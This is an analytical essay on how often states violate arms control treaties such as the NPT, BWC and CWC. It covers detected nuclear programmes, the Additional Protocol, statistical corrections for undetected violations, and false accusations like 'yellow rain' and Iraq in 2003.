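Inspectors tested this claim by taking samples at the Yongbyon plant and measuring how far the plutonium had decayed. One of plutonium's isotopes turns into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same experiment. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, though the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

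The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two apparent waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants from 1994 until 2002. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

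Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within nine months, largely because it concerned a plant they were allowed to enter. But if the breach dates from 1985, when North Korea joined the treaty with a weapons programme already under way, detection took about seven years. Exposing the declaration did not stop the programme.

### Libya, Syria and Iran

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and sought nuclear weapons on and off for decades. It eventually bought centrifuges and a weapon design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Inspectors visited its declared research reactor without discovering any of this. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. That December Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes and agreed to have them dismantled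 under international inspection, as SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* records.

Syria started building a secret reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Baker cites as one clue Syria's purchase of large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid. Syria halted deliveries after the bombing.

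Iran's secret enrichment work began in the 1980s. An exiled opposition group exposed its plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors then uncovered many years of undeclared activity. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that until the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb.

### Seven cheats or nine?

Baker adds South Korea and Yugoslavia to these five, for a total of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. South Korea's president authorised a programme in late 1974, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, and the country ratified the treaty a few months later. The Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* describes how an American official confronted South Korea's ambassador over a plant the country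 wanted to buy. When the ambassador said the plant was too small for weapons, the official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the ambassador conceded was "devastating". Yugoslavia, which had helped promote the treaty, resumed a secret programme in the 1970s.

The count of seven comes from a dataset by the political scientist Philipp Bleek. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) reports that 17 countries launched weapons programmes and ten acquired weapons, though another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes. Of those ten, only North Korea worked on a bomb while bound by an NPT promise not to build one. The other six or seven programmes failed, and six of those were run by the other states on Baker's list. The dataset's totals are therefore consistent with seven violators and allow at most one more.

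Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, uses a different dataset and counts nine NPT members with weapons programmes instead of seven. The extra two are evidently Taiwan and Romania. Taiwan's legal position is unusual because most governments stopped recognising it as a state after it joined. In Romania's known breach, scientists secretly separated only about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. Seven is the better figure for serious programmes by recognised members, but the count depends on how programmes and members are defined.

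| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | Defector; post-war inspections | Established | Programme dismantled |
| North Korea | December 1985, on joining | By February 1993 | Inspectors' samples; satellite photographs | Established | Withdrawal in 2003; bomb test in 2006 |
| Libya | 1975, on joining | December 2003 | Intercepted ship; Libyan admission | Established | Programme dismantled |
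| Syria | About 2001 | April 2008 | Israeli and American intelligence | Established | Reactor already bombed |
| Iran, to 2003 | 1980s | August 2002 | Exile group; inspections | Established | Sanctions from 2006 |
| South Korea | 1975, on joining | 1978; privately by 1975 | American intelligence | Established | Stopped under American pressure |
| Yugoslavia | 1970s | By 2000 | Participants' accounts | Established | Programme already closed |

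The dates of discovery refer to evidence of secret work. Governments had voiced vaguer suspicions about several of these countries earlier.

### Iran under the protocol

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021 as part of a nuclear deal, which later collapsed, with the United States and other powers. Baker treats Iran as the one known exception to the protocol's clean record. During the second period, inspectors acting partly on tips from governments took samples at three places Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

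This is doubtful evidence that Iran cheated under stronger inspection. In May 2025 the IAEA linked the three places to a secret programme that had run until the early 2000s. If that is right, the protocol helped inspectors find old violations. Iran's later enrichment was mostly open, and the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. Baker finds the denials hard to reconcile with how far Iran enriched its uranium, but in early 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran's conduct since 2003 is therefore graded "disputed".

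Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich it further before making weapons. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the stock was still unaccounted for in November 2026. Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

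The agency doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

More strikes followed in a second war that began in February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. That November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

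Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that holding Iran responsible for the lack of monitoring was blaming the victim. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access a legal obligation. He also said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

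Some of the missing uranium may be buried under rubble, so its absence doesn't prove diversion. But the agency has been unable to check the stock since June 2025, which makes the claim that no state has ever diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material less certain.

### Did the protocol reduce cheating?

Apart from the dispute over Iran, Baker knows of no state that pursued nuclear weapons while under an Additional Protocol. This record is much better than that of the original agreements, but also much shorter. Inspectors have used the protocol for less than three decades, and Libya's programme stayed hidden for about that long, so a secret programme that began in 2015 might not have been discovered yet.

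Governments also choose whether to accept the protocol. North Korea and Syria under Assad never did, and Libya signed only after giving up its programme. The protocol's clean record may therefore be partly due to would-be cheats staying out. But refusing it doesn't prove guilt. Brazil and Argentina have long declined it, and nobody has shown that either still wants a bomb.

Demand for nuclear weapons also seems to have fallen before the protocol existed. Kaplow finds that no country launched a new weapons programme in the 1990s, and the protocol's text wasn't ready until 1997. South Africa had given up its bombs, and Brazil and Argentina had ended their programmes. Kaplow suggests that each success made other governments more confident that their rivals would comply. He also finds that states pursued weapons less often when more members accepted full inspections, though other conditions changed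 over the same years.

Outside pressure may also explain some of the restraint. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. South Korea gave in to such pressure from the United States in the 1970s, long before the protocol.

Comparing members with and without the protocol since 1997 takes account of the general fall in demand. In Kaplow's data, which run to 2010, only Syria started a new programme in those years, and it did not have the protocol. A difference of one programme is too small to support a conclusion.

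There is better evidence that the protocol makes discovery more likely. In 2004, months after its own protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. It probably expected inspectors to find out. The protocol would also have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha, so Iraq would have had to stop its work there or move it. The protocol has therefore probably discouraged some cheating, but the record cannot show how much.

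### Why inspectors still need tips

Inspectors who can go almost anywhere still need to know where to look. Baker concludes that tips from intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites, although governments share them only when they choose. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of receiving a good tip about a secret plant. If weak access rights let them confirm only one tip in ten, the overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If stronger rights let them confirm six in ten, it rises to 30 per cent. Without tips, stronger access rights would add little.

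Inspectors can also show that a tip is wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged, and that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the invasion later that month, an American search confirmed that Iraq had not.

The tip about Syria's reactor reached the IAEA too late for inspectors to see the building. Israel and the United States had photographs from inside it before the bombing in September 2007, but the IAEA did not receive the American evidence until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had demolished the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

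## How many violations are never counted?

The violations described so far are only the ones that were detected. Better monitoring detects more violations, so a closely watched treaty can seem to have more of them than an unwatched one even if its members cheat less. A short formula shows how large this distortion can be.

### Correcting the recorded rate

Consider all the parties to a treaty over a fixed period, such as ten years. Let v be the share that violate it, d the probability that a violation becomes known within the period, and f the probability that somebody falsely accuses a state that is complying. Violators that face an accusation make up a share vd of all parties. Compliant states make up 1 − v, and a fraction f of them face an accusation too. The recorded violation rate is therefore

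r = vd + (1 − v)f.

The table compares two imaginary treaties with 1,000 parties each and no false accusations (f = 0). The inputs do not come from real treaties.

| | Unverified treaty | Verified treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that cheat | 200 (v = 20%) | 80 (v = 8%) |
| Detection probability, d | 30% | 90% |
| Violations on record | 60 (6%) | 72 (7.2%) |
| Cheats that nobody accuses | 140 | 8 |
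| All parties that nobody accuses | 940 | 928 |
| Chance that an unaccused party is cheating | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Parties break the unverified treaty two and a half times as often as the verified one, but each violation is only a third as likely to be detected, so the unverified treaty's recorded violation rate is lower.

The last row gives the chance that an unaccused party is cheating, which is v(1 − d)/(1 − vd) if there are no false accusations. A clean record is strong evidence of compliance under the verified treaty, but under the unverified one about one unaccused party in seven is cheating.

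When detection is very unlikely, the absence of detected violations is almost no evidence of compliance. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by a group of experts working with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, credits treaties with keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space, Antarctica and the deep seabed. But if we initially put the chance of a seabed violation at 1 per cent and the chance of detecting one at 5 per cent, detecting none lowers our estimate of the chance of a violation only to 0.95 per cent.

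Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

v = (r − f)/(d − f).

If there are no false accusations, the true rate is r/d, so an error in the estimate of d produces an error in the estimated true rate. A recorded rate of 6 per cent implies a true rate of 10 per cent if d is 60 per cent, 20 per cent if d is 30 per cent, and 40 per cent if d is 15 per cent.

### Estimating the chance of detection

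The most obvious way to estimate d is from detection lags. If a secret programme has the same chance h of being detected each year, its chance of being detected within t years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. At 10 per cent a year, that chance is 41 per cent after five years, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after 20. A value of d therefore means little without a stated period, and the period also matters for forecasts with a deadline.

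The lag is known only for programmes that have been discovered. Suppose half of all secret programmes are discovered after five years and the other half after 30. Someone who studied programmes begun 20 years ago would see only five-year lags and might conclude that discovery is quick and certain. Estimating d from lags requires assuming that nearly all violations are eventually discovered and that the yearly chance of discovery stays the same. Nobody can check the first assumption, and better satellites and sampling have made the second one false.

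Defeat or a change of government can work like a surprise audit, because it gives outsiders access to a state's sites and files. This happened in Iraq in 1991, in the former Soviet Union and South Africa in the 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and in Syria after 2024. Before then, other governments had publicly accused the Soviet Union over its biological weapons and Syria over its chemical ones. They had made no public accusation about South Africa's Project Coast or Libya's hidden shells, and they had missed most of Iraq's uranium enrichment. Two of the five programmes had therefore been detected, a rate of 40 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. The method also assumes that governments that fell hid their programmes about as well as those that survived, which is doubtful.

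Defectors are more likely to expose a large programme, because more people know about it. Suppose each insider independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it in a given year. A programme with 60,000 people, Ken Alibek's figure for the Soviet one, would have about a 6 per cent chance of exposure each year. A programme with 200 people would have a 0.02 per cent chance. An estimate of d based on defectors therefore assumes that undiscovered programmes are as large as discovered ones, but the undiscovered ones are probably smaller.

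### Two statistical methods

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch. If half the second batch carries marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many items are missing from two overlapping lists. With n₁ items on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the total, including items on neither list, is about n₁n₂/m.

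Suppose intelligence agencies know of 12 violations, inspectors know of 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The lists contain 16 different violations between them, so about four remain unknown. But if the inspectors had looked only where the agencies told them to, all ten violations they found might already have been on the agencies' list. The estimated total would then be 12, and the estimated number of unknown violations would be zero, even if there were others that neither had found.

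Capture–recapture requires that the lists be compiled independently and contain no false entries, and that every violation be about equally likely to appear on each list. Statisticians have used more elaborate versions of it to estimate wartime killings from lists of thousands of victims. Treaty data are much less suitable. Nuclear inspectors depend on tips from intelligence agencies, governments share evidence with their allies, and large programmes are easier to find than small ones. All three tend to make the lists overlap too much, so the method would usually underestimate the number of unseen violations.

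Economists have another approach for records that show an offence only if it was both committed and detected. Dale Poirier published a "partial observability" model in 1980, and Jonathan Feinstein later used a related one to study safety violations at American nuclear power plants and tax evasion. The model has one equation for cheating and another for detection. To separate the two, researchers usually need a factor that affects the chance of detection but not the temptation to cheat.

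An unusually cloudy year might affect detection without affecting violations, since cloud helped hide the Krasnoyarsk radar but presumably didn't influence the decision to build it. Inspections do not meet this condition, because they are supposed to discourage cheating as well as detect it. Feinstein also had many plants under a single regulator, whereas arms control offers a few dozen cases under very different treaties, so the results would depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

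None of these methods gives a reliable d for a real treaty, but comparing two treaties may require only the ratio of their d values. In the imaginary example, the recorded rates are 7.2 per cent for the verified treaty and 6 per cent for the unverified one, so the verified treaty has the lower true rate if its violations are more than 1.2 times as likely to be detected. An analyst who knows neither probability may still be confident that inspectors raise the chance of detection by more than a fifth.

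### "Yellow rain"

Undetected violations lower the recorded violation rate, while false accusations raise it, especially when real violations are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a treaty's members violate it, 30 per cent of violators are detected (d) and 2 per cent of compliant members are falsely accused (f). The recorded rate is then about 2.3 per cent, more than twice the true rate, and only 13 per cent of the accused states are guilty.

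Secretary of State Alexander Haig's charge in September 1981 that Soviet-backed forces had used toxins in Southeast Asia is probably false. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, count some 400 alleged attacks in two official American reports. No Western observer had witnessed any of the attacks. Refugees from Laos, most of them from the Hmong minority, handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots. American analysts said the material contained trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi.

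In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples with the same result. American officials then argued that the attackers had added commercially collected pollen so that the poison would lodge in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found that no two spots contained the same mixture, whereas a weapon made in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform.

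Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, identified the spots as bee droppings. In March 1984 he and Meselson watched bees in Thailand cover an acre or more with yellow spots while flying too high to be easily seen. The US government's own team saw similar showers the next month. When investigators showed bee droppings to Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, the refugees identified the droppings as the poison.

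Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, treats the question as open. He notes that the symptoms refugees described resembled trichothecene poisoning, and that defectors spoke of Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons. He also reports that nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong resistance army, so the hundreds of stories cannot be treated as independent. Meselson was a leading critic of the charge and had a position to defend, but government laboratories confirmed the finding about pollen. Without the yellow spots, little evidence remains that anyone used toxins, though some refugees may have been exposed to tear gas or other munitions.

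The US government included the yellow rain charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations, in 1984, and was still repeating it in 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987). It had not withdrawn the charge by 2021, according to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections.

The 1984 report also shows why the unit of counting matters. As Ford quotes it, the finding on the Biological Weapons Convention said in one sentence that Moscow had an offensive biological programme and that it had helped others use toxins. The first charge was right and the second was probably false, but an analyst who counts accused states instead of separate charges would record only a correct accusation.

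### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as centrifuge parts were probably for rockets. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described mobile biological weapons laboratories to the UN Security Council. His main source for this claim was an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had not let American officers question. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had made the story up.

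After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and its biological one by the mid-1990s. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons.

These claims count as two false accusations of treaty violation, one under the Biological Weapons Convention and one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The count excludes the chemical weapons charge because Iraq did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2009, so that charge concerned its obligations to the Security Council.

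UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in the months before the war without finding an active weapons programme. How much that should have changed anyone's mind depended on d, the chance that inspectors would find a programme if one existed. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief that Iraq had a programme, and put d at 90 per cent, should have lowered that belief to 9 per cent. Someone who put d at 30 per cent should have lowered it only to 41 per cent. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, which gave officials some reason to choose the lower figure for d. But a government that treats every clean inspection as proof of better hiding has in effect set d at zero, so no number of clean inspections can reduce its suspicion.

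Inspectors can disprove a false tip, but more monitoring can also raise false alarms, as it did with the Soviet test yields. So f differs from treaty to treaty and isn't necessarily lower where there is more checking.

### When the standard changes

Human rights researchers base many of their ratings of governments on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. By those ratings, governments treated people no better in 2010 than in the 1970s. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and classifying more acts as abuse. A government that behaved the same way for 30 years would therefore get worse ratings.

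Fariss built a statistical model of each country's underlying behaviour. He let the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year, but held constant the standard for records of specific events such as mass killings. He found that human rights had improved. Earlier research had found that countries that had joined the UN Convention against Torture respected human rights less, but his model reversed that result.

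David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came almost entirely from the decline in mass killings. They replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend. The size of Fariss's correction is therefore disputed, but his warning also applies to arms control, where recorded violations may rise only because someone has started looking harder.

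### The accuser's interest

The US government's compliance reports are among the most detailed public sources on alleged violations. The law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* requires the State Department to prepare them by 15 April each year. The director of national intelligence must agree to the contents, and the State Department must consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The reports cover only agreements the United States takes part in, so they leave out the treaties banning landmines and cluster bombs.

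In the April 2025 edition of its compliance report, the U.S. Department of State found that the United States had complied with all its obligations. It individually assessed Armenia, Burma, China, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Uzbekistan, none of them a U.S. treaty ally. Allies may cheat less, or the United States may confront them in private, as American officials did in 1975 when South Korea, an ally, was seeking a bomb. The reports also use "violation" for any breach of a binding obligation, however small, so a researcher can't count the findings without first sorting them by seriousness.

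Until the early 1990s the reports dealt almost entirely with the Soviet Union. Congress widened their scope by law in 1994, and coverage jumped again in 2019. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, the 2018 edition had covered only Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, and every other country profile in the 2019 edition was new. The State Department says it has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993, presumably in secret annexes when not in public. Anyone counting accused states from the public editions would therefore see a sudden rise in suspected cheating that reflected only what Washington chose to publish.

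The State Department has changed its findings on Russia's biological weapons in both directions. In 2005, as Ford records, it said Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no sign that Russia's research had a forbidden purpose, but by 2021 it was again accusing Russia of having an offensive programme. It now holds that the Soviet programme never ended, so by its own account the findings did not change because the programme stopped and restarted.

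Ford, who oversaw the 2020 edition, reads the whole series as evidence that Moscow cheats more when relations with Washington are bad. The same pattern would appear if Washington accused Moscow more readily at those times. Some of the behaviour he describes did change, since Russia built and tested the 9M729 missile, but the reports alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. A lack of reported violations can also be weak evidence of compliance. From 2010 to 2013 each edition listed no new issue under the INF Treaty, although the United States later said Russia had been flight-testing the missile since 2008.

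Governments can also hold back accusations for political reasons. The Heritage Foundation complained that the Carter administration had played down reports of chemical attacks in Southeast Asia to protect arms talks with Moscow. Tucker's account only partly supports that charge, because the administration protested to Moscow privately and published a 125-page collection of evidence in August 1980. The Heritage Foundation later called the 2012 compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity", while the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted a later one for assigning blame with little evidence.

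By law, each significant issue must stay in the reports until the governments resolve it, but the discussion can move to a secret annex. The public 2025 edition omits the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, but this does not show that the US government is satisfied. The State Department said that this edition covered events under the previous administration and that future assessments would take account of the new administration's approach to arms control.

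On nuclear testing, the public text of the 2025 edition listed a continuing concern about China but no new issue. Ten months later, Washington accused China of having tested in June 2020. The accusation came in the week New START expired, while the administration was trying to bring China into a new agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The public dates give a detection lag of more than five and a half years, but Washington may have waited for part of that time before speaking.

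## Are violation rates higher without verification?

Whether violation rates are higher without verification depends on whether we count treaties or parties. Of the 12 treaties in the table below, two of the three without any checking have an established violator, compared with three of the nine that states check from outside or by inspection. But established violators make up 0.9 per cent of the parties to the unchecked treaties, compared with 2.3 per cent of the parties to the inspected ones.

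### The combined record

| Treaty | Checking | Parties | Established violators | Alleged violators | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | None | About 145 | 2 | 0 | Under a year |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | None | 189 | 2 | 2 | 9 and 17 years |
| Seabed Treaty | None in practice | About 95 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | From outside | About 125 | 0 | 0 | – |
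| SALT I missile freeze | From outside | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| ABM Treaty | From outside | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3–5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Inspection | About 185 | 7 | 0 | 9 years (median) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Inspection | 193 | 2 | 4 | Under 1 and 8 years |
| INF Treaty | Inspection to 2001 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 years |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
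| START I | Inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| New START | Inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

The NPT row covers only members that promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the rows for two-party treaties count only Washington and Moscow. Lags refer to established violations, except for the INF Treaty, where the only violation is alleged. The table omits political promises, disputed cases such as "yellow rain", and SORT, whose limit never took effect.

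The gap between treaties could easily be due to chance. Five of the 12 treaties have an established violator. Three treaties picked at random from the 12 would include at least two of those five 36 per cent of the time (80 of the 220 possible combinations).

The 12 treaties are also a hand-picked sample. Wan and colleagues found no oversight in nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements, or about 50, and only three of those are in the table. If none of the others had a violator, the violation rate for unchecked agreements would be 2 in 50, or 4 per cent, instead of 67 per cent. Nobody has checked them all for violations. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the Uppsala arms control database has datasets on agreements, weapons, verification mechanisms and links between agreements, but none on violations.

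### By party and by year

Three treaties have nearly every country as a member, which makes them easier to compare.

| | BWC | CWC | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established violators per party | 2/189 = 1.1% (0.1–3.8%) | 2/193 = 1.0% (0.1–3.7%) | 7/185 = 3.8% (1.5–7.6%) |
| Party-years, roughly | 7,000 | 5,200 | 8,600 |
| Established violations per 1,000 party-years | 0.3 (0.03–1.0) | 0.4 (0.05–1.4) | 0.8 (0.3–1.7) |
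| Violators per party, with allegations | 4/189 = 2.1% (0.6–5.3%) | 6/193 = 3.1% (1.2–6.6%) | 7/185 = 3.8% (1.5–7.6%) |

The brackets contain exact 95 per cent intervals, which suit small counts. Each interval covers, roughly, every true rate under which the recorded number of violators would not be surprising. When none of a treaty's n parties is a recorded violator, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. For the Seabed Treaty, which has 95 parties and no recorded violators, the limit is 3.8 per cent, so its record is compatible with a true violation rate as high as the NPT's recorded rate.

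The party-years allow for states that joined late. Most of those for the NPT come from Kaplow's data, which contain 5,662 country-years of membership up to 2010, excluding the five permitted nuclear powers. The following 16 years, with about 185 members, add roughly 3,000.

The BWC and the CWC have almost the same recorded rate. If the most debatable omission under each is added (Iraq after 1991 for the BWC, Russia for the CWC), each has three violators among about 190 parties, or 1.6 per cent. The NPT's recorded rate is more than three times as high as either convention's, and the NPT accounts for seven of the nine established violators of inspected treaties. Without the NPT, the rate for inspected treaties falls to 2 in 201, or 1.0 per cent, almost the same as for unchecked treaties.

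Counting the NPT as an inspected treaty also overstates how much inspection took place. Members are supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining, but Kaplow found that only 55 per cent had one in 1995, rising to 87 per cent by 2010. Many of those agreements came with a "small quantities protocol", which exempts countries with little nuclear material from most inspection. Until 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no means of checking that a country qualified. Yet no state is known to have used this exemption to hide a weapons programme. Most of the exempt countries had no nuclear industry with which to cheat, so a comparison of NPT members that ignored this would wrongly suggest that inspection causes cheating.

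The violation rate per party-year is much higher for treaties between the superpowers. The ABM Treaty had one violation in 60 party-years, or 17 per 1,000, which is about 20 times the NPT's rate. Unlike most members of the large treaties, both parties to the ABM Treaty had the technology it restricted and a rival to use it against.

### Counting only states that could cheat

A fairer denominator would leave out countries that never had a weapons programme. UNIDIR estimates that about 25 states had an offensive biological programme in the past century. The two established violators are 8 per cent of these, with an interval of 1 to 26 per cent. Eight CWC members declared stocks of chemical weapons, and two of them, Syria and Libya, kept some back. That is 25 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 65 per cent.

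The CWC's violation rate now looks three times as high as the BWC's, but the two groups differ. The eight still had chemical weapons when they joined, whereas many of the 25 had closed their biological programmes long before the BWC existed. If the CWC's denominator is instead the 14 members that declared former chemical weapons factories, its rate drops to 14 per cent. Both denominators are also slightly circular, because starting a secret programme puts a state in the group.

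The United States and the Soviet Union had the only two biological weapons programmes known to be capable of causing mass casualties. If we count only those two states, the BWC's violation rate is one in two. Under the CWC, the same two powers declared by far the largest chemical stocks, and both destroyed what they had declared while inspectors watched.

### Allegations, scale and duration

If allegations are included, the CWC has a higher violation rate than the BWC, 3.1 per cent against 2.1. Most of the allegations are American. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the US diplomatic service's professional association, described the United States as the only government that published reports on other countries' compliance. It added that the reports used terms such as "likely violation" where the evidence or the obligation was unclear. Counting each allegation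 as half a violation gives three violators under the BWC (1.6 per cent) and four under the CWC (2.1 per cent). The weight of one half is arbitrary, but any weight above zero puts the CWC ahead, because it has twice as many alleged violators.

This may only show that the CWC provides more grounds for accusation. It requires declarations, and a state can be accused of submitting an incomplete one, while the BWC has no such requirement.

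Violation rates under the BWC and the CWC are similar when measured by duration. Under the BWC, the Soviet programme lasted 17 years and South Africa's about 13, a total of about 30 years of violation in some 7,000 party-years. Under the CWC, Syria's violation lasted 11 years and Libya's eight, a total of 19 years in 5,200 party-years. Each total is about 0.4 per cent of the treaty's party-years. If every allegation is true, and Russia never closed the Soviet programme, the shares are about 1.5 per cent for the BWC and 1.3 per cent for the CWC.

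Scale matters much more, though the comparison depends on whether scale means the size of the programme or the number of deaths. No known violation of the CWC was as large as the Soviet biological programme. But the only deaths firmly linked to that programme are the 66 or more at Sverdlovsk, while the Syrian chemical attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma killed more than 120. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the danger is that a government builds a forbidden capability or that it uses one.

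### One government under many treaties

Comparing one government's behavior across treaties avoids some of the differences between states. Moscow belonged to all the treaties in the table. Its two established violations were of the BWC and the ABM Treaty, which are among the six treaties without inspectors. It has no established violation of the five with inspectors, though it has been accused of violating two of them, the CWC and, after inspections had ended, the INF Treaty. Ford, usually a severe critic of Russia, says long-range nuclear weapons are the area where it consistently complied after the Cold War.

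If Moscow had picked two of the 11 treaties to violate at random, there would have been a 27 per cent chance (6/11 × 5/10) that both were among the six without inspections. A bigger problem is that both violations began by 1981, and the first of these treaties to put inspectors on Soviet soil took effect in 1988. Ford thinks Moscow cheats more when relations with Washington are bad, which fits the two cases equally well.

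Inspectors also didn't stop Russia from openly abandoning the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft and provided for inspections. Russia "suspended" the treaty in 2007, although, according to Ford, the treaty gave it no right to.

An even narrower comparison is between the INF Treaty's first 13 years, when it had inspectors, and its last 18, when it did not. Russia's alleged violation began in the second period. But if a violation had been equally likely to begin in any year, there would have been a 58 per cent chance of it beginning in that period anyway.

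### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies try to correct for differences between states that a simple count ignores. Reddie's *Governing Insecurity*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses almost exactly the question of this section. Reddie built a new dataset of arms control agreements to test how four design features affect compliance: the type of agreement, its membership, its verification and whether it has an expiry date. The abstract does not give the direction or size of any effect, so it cannot be used to choose between the estimates here.

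Most of the other work concerns the NPT. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier studies of whether the treaty is associated with less proliferation. Six found that it is, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The main difficulty is again the selection effect. As CSIS points out, a member that never wanted nuclear weapons looks the same in the data as one that wanted them and joined under pressure.

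Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to join in each year, then matching members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, almost six times the 1.14 per cent chance for members.

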